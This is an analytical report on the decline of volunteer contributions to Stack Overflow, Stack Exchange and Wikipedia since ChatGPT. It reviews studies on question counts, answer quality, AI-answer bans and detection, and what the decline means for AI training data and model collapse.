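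Consumers averaged about 1.1 answers per week at the start of the study, and their average rose by 0.175 when ChatGPT appeared. Producers' average fell by about 0.22, from about 3.8. Consumers' answers also became more similar to those GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, while producers' answers barely changed in this respect. Kim and colleagues infer that some consumers had always been willing to give back to the community but had lacked the knowledge or confidence, and that AI reduced the effort enough for them to do it. The researchers could not observe whether anyone used ChatGPT, and within a week of its release Stack Overflow banned answers written with it.

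The averages make the change look more encouraging than it was, because many more people stopped answering questions than started. Of the consumers who had answered questions in the first year, 2,802 continued and 4,506 stopped, while only 611 others started. The number who answered therefore fell from 7,308 to 3,413. The average rose partly because those who stopped had been answering little. Some turnover would have happened anyway, since people often leave a programming site when their project ends, and the study has no comparison group without access to ChatGPT.

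The 611 newcomers are still evidence that making answers easier to write can bring people in. They were about 15% of the consumers who had answered nothing in the first year, and they answered more often than those who left had. However, the share of consumers' answers that askers accepted fell by 2 percentage points at ChatGPT's release and kept falling, while producers' share rose at first by about as much. Newcomers may therefore find answers easier to write but receive less recognition for them.

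### When people choose to help train AI

In a study of 205 Swiss residents, 91.7% agreed to donate their anonymized chatbot conversations for training an open-source model, even though the conversations could reveal their political views. For the study, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming ballot initiatives, using Apertus, an open model from two Swiss universities.

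In 120 written comments, participants described donating as a way to improve AI tools, support democracy or contribute to research. Helping to train a model gave these people a warm glow. Commercial training seems to have had the opposite effect on the photographers, which suggests that people object less to AI training itself than to who benefits and whether anyone asked them.

The comparison is limited because donating took almost no effort. The participants had already had their conversations, so E was a single click, and even a slight wish to be useful would be enough. Writing a careful answer takes half an hour. The participants had also agreed to join a non-commercial research project in a country where people tend to trust public institutions. A company that asked the same question might get a very different answer.

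Wildemann and Ambach also varied how they asked. Some participants saw a label that summarized where the data would go and how the project would protect it, and some could set limits on its use. Neither feature noticeably changed the donation rate, which was already too high to rise much. But participants who could set limits did so, so many people who were glad to donate did not want the project to use their data for everything.

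## How far contributions have fallen

Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, has the clearest record of how much volunteers still contribute. Anyone can use the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public copy of its database, to count the questions asked in any month since 2008. People asked 969 questions in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

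### Stack Overflow month by month

Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from late October:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

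By October 24, people had asked another 808 questions, a pace of about 1,040 for the full month. Even in August 2008, when the site was in a closed test, its users asked 3,744 questions, according to the blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*.

The decline sped up after 2022. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports that annual totals stayed above 2 million from 2013 through 2017 and had fallen to 1.34 million by 2022. They then dropped to 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025.

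The existing volunteer data is still there, but people have nearly stopped adding to it. Stack Overflow has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and developers can go on training models on them. At September's rate, people would need about two thousand years to ask another 24 million questions.

### Why published counts differ

Published versions of these figures differ, mainly because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so the count for a given month usually shrinks as moderators and users delete posts. For July 2026, PPC Land found 1,442 questions in early August, 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) gave 1,304 in mid-August, and Cornelißen found 1,175 in late October. Older months change less. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses data ending in 2022, puts the March 2014 peak at 209,224, about 1% above the current figure.

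Deletions can't explain every difference, because some counts have risen. For December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862 questions and PPC Land later gave 3,314, but Cornelißen's figure is 4,166. The count for June 2026 rose from 1,076 in August to 1,705 in October. Moderators may have restored some questions, or the company may have changed what the database includes, but neither source explains the increases.

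These revisions matter when the monthly numbers are this small. In August, PPC Land's data showed a 34% rise from June to July, which could have been a sign of recovery, but the October data show a 31% fall between the same two months.

Some published figures are wrong. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the number of monthly questions at about 300 in early January, which was probably the count for the first few days of the month.

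### Answers and votes

Answers have fallen too. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) counts questions and answers together. Stack Overflow users wrote roughly 110,000 posts a week in early 2016 and 60,000 in 2022. Weekly posts fell to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release and to 30,000 by May 2024.

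Votes seem to have fallen about as fast as posts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted the votes each post received in its first five weeks and found no detectable change after ChatGPT appeared, so half as many posts would mean half as many votes on new posts. A reader commenting on a 2023 Stack Overflow blog post reported, from the site's own analytics, that questions and answers had fallen by more than 70% since May 2020, and upvotes and accepted answers by 60% to 80%. May 2020 was a pandemic peak, but the reader found declines almost as large since June 2019.

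The fall in contributions has severely reduced the supply of new preference data. If every new question produced one usable pair of answers, September's rate would yield about 11,600 pairs a year. WorldPM, the preference model trained on Stack Exchange votes, used about 15 million pairs.

### The decline before ChatGPT

The number of questions posted each month on Stack Overflow had fallen by almost half before ChatGPT was released. Many users blame the site's strict moderation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the decline to 2014, when moderators became more efficient at closing questions and removing those they considered poor. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, received no response or were given negative scores without explanation. The company admitted in 2018 that too many people found the site "hostile or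 elitist".

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. March 2014 was the busiest month, but 2016 was the busiest year, and *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* dates the sustained decline to March 2018. If moderation drove people away, it did so slowly. Stricter moderation also lowers the count even if just as many people are asking, because the count excludes deleted questions.

The site may also have been running out of common questions. One programmer quoted in Futurism's *Stack Underflow* rarely needed to ask anything new, because others had already asked about most ordinary problems. A good archive reduces the need for new contributions, so this kind of decline does not mean people have become less willing to help.

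The drop after 2022 was much larger than the earlier decline would predict. People asked 109,000 questions in 2025. If the annual total had kept falling at its average rate between 2016 and 2022, about 141,000 a year, they would have asked about 910,000. Even at the faster rate between 2020 and 2022, about 259,000 a year, they would have asked about 560,000.

Old complaints about moderation can't explain a gap that large, but AI may not account for all of it. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the 2023 moderators' strike and later changes to the site's AI policy also interrupted the trend.

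### Estimating ChatGPT's effect

To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. They chose Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, and the Russian-language Stack Overflow because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in China or Russia. They also chose Stack Exchange's sites for university-level and research mathematics because ChatGPT was still weak at mathematics.

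They used a method called difference-in-differences, which asks how much more one group changed than another. Their model was:

ln(posts on site p in week t) = α_p + λ_t + β × D + error

Here α_p accounts for each site's usual size and λ_t for anything that affected all the sites in the same week, such as a holiday. D is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures Stack Overflow's change relative to the other sites. The estimate of β was −0.163. Because the model uses logarithms, this is a relative fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%. For example, if Stack Overflow's posts fell by 20% and the other sites' by 6%, Stack Overflow would have 0.80/0.94 = 85% of the posts it would have had with a 6% fall.

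The 15% is an average over the first six months. The effect grew as more people started using ChatGPT and leveled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. The average for questions alone was 10%, with weaker statistical support.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a minimum, since some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, and this would have reduced activity on the comparison sites too. The main threat to the estimate is that something else could have hurt Stack Overflow at the same time but spared the other four. The moderators' strike can't have done so, because it began in June 2023, just after the data ends.

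The differences between programming languages also suggest that ChatGPT contributed to the decline. Posts about widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript fell the most, and ChatGPT was trained on more code in those languages. Posts about CUDA, a tool for running AI and other programs on graphics chips, may even have increased. Strict moderation doesn't obviously explain this pattern.

The estimate covers only the start of the decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stopped at May 2023 because language models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the other sites could no longer serve as an unaffected comparison. It is therefore less certain how much of the total decline since 2022 is due to AI, though the size of the drop suggests that AI caused most of it.

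### Why Reddit's programming forums held up

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) examined Stack Overflow and Reddit up to March 2023. It estimated that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic, by comparing it with a weighted mix of other popular websites that had tracked it closely before ChatGPT. Questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics also fell markedly compared with the same months a year earlier. The study found no evidence of a decline on Reddit forums about the same topics, which suggests that programmers had not simply stopped asking one another for help.

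Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to "social fabric", the ties between people who know one another and enjoy talking. A programmer who visits a Reddit forum to argue about tools or show off a project gets something that a chatbot doesn't replace. Stack Overflow discourages that kind of conversation, so its users lose less by leaving.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it directly. The two sites also differ in their moderation and in what people post. Several topics had no comparable Reddit forum, and data was missing for the forums on JavaScript, jQuery and Django. Chatbots have also become much better since March 2023, so the result doesn't show whether activity on Reddit's forums has declined since then.

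### Askers and answerers

People who ask questions have the most obvious reason to switch to a chatbot, and when they leave, volunteers have fewer questions to answer. Suppose 500 volunteers each want to answer one question a day. In March 2014 they would have had about 6,700 new questions a day to choose from. In September 2026 they would have had 32, too few for most of them to contribute. The fall in answers is therefore a poor measure of how willing people are to help.

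In Stack Overflow's annual survey of more than 30,000 technologists, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions (Stack Overflow, 2026), according to a company statement reproduced by Slashdot. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post, quotes the survey as also finding that 29% ask fewer questions and 27% contribute less. Even if these figures are right, they understate the change, because people who have left the site are less likely to answer its survey.

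Burtch and colleagues found that newer users left first. After ChatGPT's release, the average age of the accounts asking questions rose steadily. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues instead grouped posts by how many their writers had already made, and measured each group's decline relative to the Russian and mathematics sites:

| Writer's earlier posts | Relative fall in posts |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
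| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

First-time posters declined the least here, which seems to contradict the other study. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who opens an account, reads for three years and then posts a first question is an established user by account age but a new one by number of posts. The studies also used different comparisons, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues leave the question open.

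Answerers may have written less for reasons besides a shortage of questions. Experienced and expert users cut back more on answering than on asking. All posts together fell 15% while questions fell 10%, which also implies that answers fell faster than questions, although both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could be chance. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answers brought less recognition once fewer developers were looking at them.

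Kenny Ching, a business school researcher at the University of Auckland, tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Less established users tended to leave first, but the departure rate among high-reputation users kept rising, which narrowed the gap. InfrastructureNews (2026) reports that these experts began withdrawing faster in 2022. Ching attributes their withdrawal to "signal compression", meaning that years of specialist knowledge no longer stand out when a chatbot's answer looks as good as an expert's.

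Headlines about experts fleeing overstate these results, since less experienced users still left earlier. The cause is also uncertain. The News International concludes that AI, not strict moderation, was the main reason top contributors left, but ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November 2022. If the acceleration began much earlier that year, ChatGPT can't have started it, though other AI tools might have. Experts may also have left because they ran out of interesting questions rather than because they lost recognition, and departure dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

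### Wikipedia and other communities

PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% over a year, while automated crawlers pushed its total visits up. Most readers never edit Wikipedia, so the site can lose many of them to chatbots without losing any edits. Over several years, though, fewer readers probably means fewer new editors, because people usually read an encyclopedia before they start correcting it. Existing editors may also write less, as they did after China blocked Chinese Wikipedia, which caused a much larger loss of readers.

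Reddit has a different measurement problem because some of its posts may come from bots. 虎嗅网 reports that in August 2026 the developer Pieter Levels complained that promotional bots had taken over the site. Levels gave no count, but even a modest share of bot posts could keep a forum's volume level while people contribute less.

Other question-and-answer sites had trouble both before and after ChatGPT. Yahoo Answers closed in 2021 (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*). According to 虎嗅网, Quora is turning itself into a service that offers access to AI models.

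The Russian and Chinese programming sites held up better than Stack Overflow until at least May 2023, but the limited access to ChatGPT that protected them did not last. Communities that deal with personal circumstances may be protected for longer. HigherStudyAbroad, the Facebook group for Bangladeshi students, still had a large membership in August 2026, although that doesn't show how many members post.

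Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 users of online knowledge communities in English and Chinese and interviewed 11. These users increasingly relied on AI for convenience but still turned to other people when a question was complex or ambiguous, or when trust mattered. The researchers recruited partly through Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, so they would have missed many people who had already stopped using such communities. Even so, the respondents expected the number of contributions to keep falling.

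## What happens to the quality of what is still contributed

The questions people post on Stack Overflow are harder and more unusual, on average, than those they posted before ChatGPT. That could make each new contribution more useful to AI developers, though there are far fewer of them. Other changes could make contributions less useful. On at least one site, experts have left and more questions go unanswered. Some text that looks like volunteer work also now comes from chatbots.

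### Harder and less common questions

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million Stack Overflow questions from November 2020 to November 2025. Four people labeled 324 of them as basic, intermediate or advanced, and all four agreed on 124. The researchers checked a language model's labels against those 124, then had it label 54,600 randomly chosen Python questions.

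Before ChatGPT, about a third of the questions were basic and 15% were advanced. Three years later, 6.7% were basic and 53.8% were advanced. Han and colleagues also measured the complexity of the code people posted by counting its branches and loops. Across 13 programming languages, complexity was only about 4.9% above its earlier trend. Questions have become harder by both measures, but how much harder is less clear.

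Han and colleagues conclude that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely confined to topics Stack Overflow already covered well, which chatbots had presumably learned best. Their evidence that the loss was so concentrated is thin. After ChatGPT's release, the trend in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points a week for common tags and by 0.11 for rare ones. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but so few questions carry rare tags that the second could easily be real too. The comparison between programming languages is more convincing. All 30 in the study lost questions, and the most popular ones generally lost the most.

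Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University found a similar shift in the first months after ChatGPT's release. As Knowledge at Wharton reports, they analyzed about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions and called a question novel if nobody had used its combination of tags before. Posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. (A new combination of tags usually means a new problem, but some people just label ordinary problems oddly.)

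The increase in novel questions can't have lasted. If 1,672 questions are 3.9% of the earlier number, people had been asking about 43,000 novel questions a month, but in December 2025 they asked only 4,166 questions of any kind. Advanced questions have also become scarcer. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, people posted about 16,400 of them in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025. A developer collecting new data would get harder questions on average, but far fewer of every kind.

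The questions people still asked during the early decline also seem to have been better. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates that ChatGPT had reduced the number of questions by 27.88% by May 2023, and reports that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially.

### What harder questions are worth as training data

Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, found that casual users of Stack Exchange asked about 18.2% fewer questions after ChatGPT arrived, and that the questions they still asked became more complex and more novel. Questions from the site's most active users didn't change in this way. Casual users may want a quick answer and so take easy problems to a chatbot, posting only the ones it can't solve.

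A 2025 article from Rotterdam School of Management, where both researchers work, suggests that this could give AI developers better training data and so better models. It also warns that the public loses knowledge when people ask a private chatbot instead of an open forum.

When people who mainly answer questions ask one, it is still more likely to be about something new than a question from someone who mainly asks. Kim and colleagues found that in the year after ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of the questions from people who mainly answer had a tag that didn't exist before the release, compared with 1.9% of the questions from people who mainly ask. This doesn't contradict Quinn and Gutt, who measured how each group changed, not how the groups compared. A site that loses the people who mainly answer also loses some of its most original questions.

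The value of harder questions as data depends on what a developer wants a model to learn. For programming skill, an unusual problem with a worked solution is probably worth more than another question about loops. For alignment, the easy questions may matter more. Explain Like I'm Five consists of simple questions by design, and the nurse's account of shivering is useful because she carefully explained something any doctor would find obvious. Answers like hers show how to explain something to a complete beginner without condescension. If beginners take their questions to chatbots first, new examples of this kind will run out before new examples of expert debugging do. The loss isn't urgent, since the old explanations still exist and still apply.

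### Fewer experts and more unanswered questions

A hard question is much less useful to a developer if nobody answers it. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) examines all 54,637 questions posted between 2016 and 2025 on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site about programming for the Ethereum blockchain. The last column of the table shows how many accepted answers came from users with at least 10,000 reputation points.

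| Year | Questions | Never answered | Answered questions with an accepted answer | Median wait for an answer | Accepted answers from top users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,014 | 12.5% | 59.7% | 2.3 hours | 48.5% |
| 2020 | 3,742 | 21.3% | 50.4% | 2.6 hours | 53.5% |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 18.1% | 40.2% | 3.4 hours | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 873 | 31.0% | 35.2% | 12.8 hours | 23.6% |

ChatGPT cannot explain all of this, because most of the fall in acceptance and nearly all of the loss of experts came before its release. The long waits came later, but they may have another cause, because cryptocurrency prices slumped in 2022 and 2023 and interest in Ethereum probably fell with them. The partial return of top users in 2025 was measured from only 212 accepted answers.

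The share of questions with an accepted answer fell by 9.40 percentage points between 2016–2022 and 2023–2025. Abdelaziz also found that almost none of this fall came from a move to subjects that are harder to resolve, since it would have been 9.32 points if the mix of topics had stayed the same. Users with fewer than 100 reputation points asked 41% of the questions before 2023 and 66% afterwards, and newcomers have always had more trouble getting a satisfactory answer. This shift could explain up to 59% of the fall. The true figure is probably lower, because the database shows users' current reputation rather than their reputation when they asked, and recent arrivals have had little time to earn any.

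Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, since someone who solves their problem with a chatbot may never come back to accept a good answer. But developers gave accepted answers extra credit in both of the large preference datasets built from Stack Exchange, and nearly two thirds of the questions with answers on this site now have no accepted answer. A question with no answer can still serve as a prompt, but it can't provide a demonstration or a preference pair.

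### How thinner voting adds noise

Preference pairs also depend on enough people voting. Suppose one of two answers really is better, and each voter picks it with probability 0.6, independently of the others. With n voters (an odd number, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority picks the better answer is:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With five voters, the better answer wins with three, four or five votes, so the probability is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

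More votes make a label more reliable, and a developer with less reliable labels needs more pairs to learn the same thing. With five votes, 68.3% of the labels are right and 31.7% are wrong. Each wrong label cancels out a right one, which leaves a net signal of about 36.5%. The number of pairs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the net signal, so it is about 1/0.365², or 7.5 times as many as with perfect labels.

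| Votes per pair | Majority is right | Wrong labels | Pairs needed to match 100 perfect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% | about 750 |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | about 210 |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | about 110 |

Each pair gets few votes, and the number of new pairs is collapsing. Few votes per pair would do little harm if there were more pairs to make up for it, because spreading votes widely is more efficient. 750 pairs with five votes each take 3,750 votes, while 110 pairs with 101 votes each take more than 11,000.

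Real voters can see the score before they vote, so their votes aren't independent, and a hundred of them contain less information than you would expect from the table. Extra votes reduce random errors, but when most voters make the same mistake, extra votes make the wrong label more likely. If each voter has only a 40% chance of picking the better answer, perhaps because the worse one is funnier, 101 votes will produce the wrong label 98% of the time.

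Answers may now get fewer votes each. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change up to mid-2023, and Kim and colleagues couldn't follow votes over time because the public copy of the data they used gives only running totals. But an answer usually collects votes for years, and one posted in 2026 will have far fewer visitors to vote on it than one posted in 2014.

### Answers that volunteers didn't write

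Five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's moderators banned its answers because they read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them, according to *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026). The paper examines 3.8 million answers posted between January 2019 and March 2024 on 170 other Stack Exchange sites, many of which announced similar rules.

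Liu used a list of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. To see whether this could be chance, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been about equally common. The largest increase for any of these lists was about 7%.

The change varied widely between sites. On the third of sites where people had revised their answers least, the words became about 29% more common relative to the comparison lists, while on the third where people had revised most, there was no change. Small technical support sites, such as those for Magento and Monero, had some of the largest increases, while Skeptics and Role-playing Games had no increase.

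The pattern also appears among answers nobody edited, and it follows how often people revise their own answers, not how often others correct them, so it probably isn't explained by careful editors on some sites cleaning up the AI text. Perhaps people who return to improve their answers also prefer to write them themselves. Liu found the pattern while screening 15 site traits, not by testing a prediction, so it needs confirmation elsewhere.

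These figures measure how many answers contain the words, not how many came from AI. Before ChatGPT, only 5.6% of answers contained any of them, so a 14% increase in that share affects less than one answer in a hundred. Some AI answers contain none of the words, and some people may have picked them up from reading chatbot output. A developer who applies one filter or one estimate to all of Stack Exchange will be wrong about many of its sites.

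Undetected AI answers can also mislead voters. Liu cites a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with accepted human ones, in which about half of ChatGPT's contained incorrect information. Users still preferred ChatGPT's answers about a third of the time, usually for their style. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but many answers from 2023 are still in the archive with their votes. Askers may have been harder to mislead. They accepted fewer answers from people who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT, and Kim and colleagues found that neither harder questions nor more competition seemed to explain this. Possible explanations include errors in AI-assisted answers and a preference for established experts.

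### What bans on AI answers did

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, compared 15 Stack Exchange sites that banned AI answers by April 2023 with 85 similar sites that had not. A detection program flagged 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as AI-written. That share dropped sharply on sites with a ban and rose slightly on the others, so the bans seem to have reduced AI answers without eliminating them.

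After a ban, people asked about 13% more questions. The number of answers per question didn't change, but the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of roughly 16%. Both effects came from sites about subjects such as culture, the arts and everyday life, while science and technology sites showed no clear change. When Ma and colleagues used a method better suited to bans with different starting dates, the average effects across all sites were no longer statistically significant, but the effects on the non-technical sites remained.

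On those non-technical sites, questions and answers became longer, more subjective and more concerned with other people. More experienced users also did more of the asking and answering. Ma and colleagues present the slower answers as a drawback, which they are for the person waiting. For alignment data, though, the bans seem worthwhile, because a model learns as much from an answer that took two days as from one that took ten minutes. However, the study covers barely four months of 2022 and 2023, and it measures speed and style but not accuracy.

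*Unraveling the Impact* examines Stack Overflow's ban on AI text, using a Reddit programming forum as the comparison. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex and received more upvotes, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer newcomers took part. The ban may not have caused the drop in volume, because ChatGPT had appeared only days earlier and drew far more people away from Stack Overflow than from Reddit. There is stronger evidence that the ban changed the answers themselves. In an experiment with 440 people, contributors made more effort to display their knowledge when AI text was banned.

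### The work of detection

Volunteers usually enforce these bans. Gilbert, the AskHistorians moderator, cites estimates that put the AI-written share at about 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia but as much as 40% on LinkedIn. Volunteers' work is probably one reason for the difference, but the sites differ in many other ways that may also contribute.

This work is unpleasant even with a good detector, because most answers still come from people. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are AI-written, close to the rate Ma and colleagues found, and a moderator's method catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of human answers. It would flag 36 AI answers and 48 human ones, so more than half of the moderator's accusations would be false. In May 2023, Stack Overflow's moderators were told to stop relying on AI detectors, so they had to rely on their own judgment.

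These mistakes have happened on AskHistorians. Gilbert describes users accusing one another of being AI, and in one case the accused was a famous historian who had contributed for years. The targets are often people who learned English as a second language, especially in former Commonwealth countries, or people with disabilities. The moderators remove public accusations, allow some uses of AI and hear appeals, but they have still banned real people by mistake, and Gilbert has seen some of them withdraw from the community.

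Each wrongful ban removes a person who was willing to write long, careful answers without pay. If the mistakes fall mainly on people whose English is formal or unusual, the remaining text will also represent a narrower group of writers. A forum's text can therefore become less varied even as the share written by humans rises, and a developer who sees only the surviving posts would have no way to notice the lost variety.

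### Small-language Wikipedias

Machine translation causes a similar problem for Wikipedia's smaller language editions. With a translation tool, someone who barely knows a language can produce hundreds of articles in it, and some small editions have filled up with text that no fluent speaker has checked. The amount is hard to estimate because recognizing a bad translation takes a fluent reader, and these editions have very few.

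Volunteers' writing probably matters more to AI in these languages than in any others. Han and colleagues cite several studies showing that language models do substantially worse in languages with little training text. For some of those languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text online, so a developer who wants to improve a model has little choice but to use it. There may also be few other volunteers, since even Aya found only one active annotator for Sindhi.

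The same editions have the weakest defenses. English Wikipedia can rely on thousands of editors and on classifiers trained on their past decisions, while a small edition may depend on two or three people working in their spare time. Vandalism detectors won't help much, because a bad translation contains no insults and often looks like an ordinary article. A ban on AI text won't help either unless someone can tell which articles break it.

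Mistakes can then circulate, because a translation model that learns invented words from Wikipedia will use them in its next translations, and someone may paste those into new articles. A few thousand bad articles in a small language can outnumber everything fluent speakers have written, while in English they would disappear among millions of better ones.

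## What models lose, and what replaces volunteers

When volunteers contribute less each month, the data they have already contributed stays usable. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) used 60.5 million archived posts from Stack Overflow and a related site to build a new training collection. The nurse's explanation of shivering is also as good now as it was in 2016, because fevers still work the same way.

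A drop in new volunteer contributions does the most harm where the world has changed since volunteers wrote the existing ones. Material written in 2016 doesn't cover a programming tool released in 2026. Tax rules and medical advice also change, as do norms, such as which words for a disability people consider respectful. Small languages have a different problem, because volunteers never wrote enough in them.

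Some of what volunteers still post covers subjects where developers need data. Han and colleagues found that subjects with little existing material on Stack Overflow have gained a larger share of its questions, though the total number of questions is much smaller. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) examined Stack Exchange questions from July 2024 to July 2025 and found that some of the most viewed ones were about emerging technologies, and that an older language model predicted the vocabulary of these technologies badly.

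The stock of existing text can shrink too. The training data for Apertus, the open Swiss model, excludes websites that now block AI crawlers, including their pages in old crawls (*Apertus*, 2025). A forum can therefore withdraw text it published years ago, but only from developers who choose to honor the block.

### Direct tests of the loss

The evidence on what models lose is thin. Researchers have tested models on recent questions and trained models without certain websites, but nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the decline in contributions.

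*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how models handle new questions. It tested two models from 2024 on a total of 482 Stack Overflow questions about Java projects. AI judges scored each response from 1 to 10, using the accepted answer as a reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 on questions from before its training data ended and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some responses to older questions repeated the volunteers' accepted answers almost word for word, so the models had probably memorized them. Giving Claude tools to search the projects' code raised its score on later questions only to 5.68.

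This suggests the models did better when volunteers had already answered the question. But Stack Overflow's questions were also getting harder during these years, which could explain part of the drop. Another study, *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), had only 71 recent Python questions, too few for a firm conclusion about questions the models hadn't seen.

Newer models still have trouble with software that changes. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on functions from 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, comparing functions that stayed the same in every version with functions that were added, removed or altered. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on the stable functions and 86.4 on the changing ones, while the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9. The gap was widest for the most recent library versions. Newer models had a smaller gap,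 but it widened with each library release even when three of the models were allowed to reason at length before answering.

People have had less time to write about a recent version, so there would be less text about it even if Stack Overflow were thriving. The decline of forums therefore may not be the cause of this gap. Models also learn from code and documentation, and training mixes text about many versions together. Cipollone and colleagues found that giving models a description of the required function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, whereas stating the library's version made no difference.

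Documentation doesn't fully solve the problem either. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Asaduzzaman and Tian, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 real changes to Python libraries. Without comprehensive documentation, only 42.55% of the programs the models wrote ran. Structured documentation and larger models raised this to 66.36%. The models sometimes followed what they had learned in training even when the prompt contained newer information. A volunteer who has hit an error can warn others about it, which official documentation often doesn't do.

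Removing text from training is a more direct test. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with and without pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling. Excluding those sites removed 8% of the text. The share of documents with a passage matching Stack Exchange fell from 0.539% to 0.348%.

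Models trained with the opted-out pages averaged 42.5 on ten general tests, and models trained without them averaged 42.8, which isn't a meaningful difference. Also removing more than a thousand news sites gave 42.6. But the models trained without opted-out pages did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false claims designed to mislead, and a related experiment found a loss in medical knowledge. Most of the missing pages came from news, science and health publishers, not volunteers. The models were also small, and the tests didn't measure how well a model treats a person asking for help.

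In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) instead made Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, "unlearn" one source at a time. They trained it to give the chosen text a lower probability, and retrained it on other text whenever its performance on that text slipped. Forgetting highly rated Stack Exchange answers particularly hurt its performance on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and its handling of long texts. This is better evidence that the answers matter, but unlearning is a rough substitute for never having seen the text, and the model is now very old.

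*ExpGuard* (2026) reports an experiment in which a safety classifier was trained without human-written examples, which had not necessarily come from volunteers. The classifier's score for spotting harmful prompts fell from 85.7 to 81.3 on public benchmarks but hardly changed on the project's own test. A developer who had used only the project's test would have missed the drop.

### Model collapse

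Text from a model is the obvious replacement for missing human text, but using it repeatedly can cause model collapse, in which each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output and the results get worse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that models lose rare cases early on, and that their output later narrows until it no longer resembles the original data.

The loss of rare cases follows from sampling. Suppose one in a hundred explanations of shivering compares the body to a thermostat, and a model that has learned this writes 100 explanations to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the comparison is:

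0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If that happens, the next model has no example of the comparison to learn from. The next generation runs a similar risk even if that doesn't happen.

Keeping the human explanations in every training set prevents this, because the comparison stays in the data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites work in which even a small reserve of real data helped.

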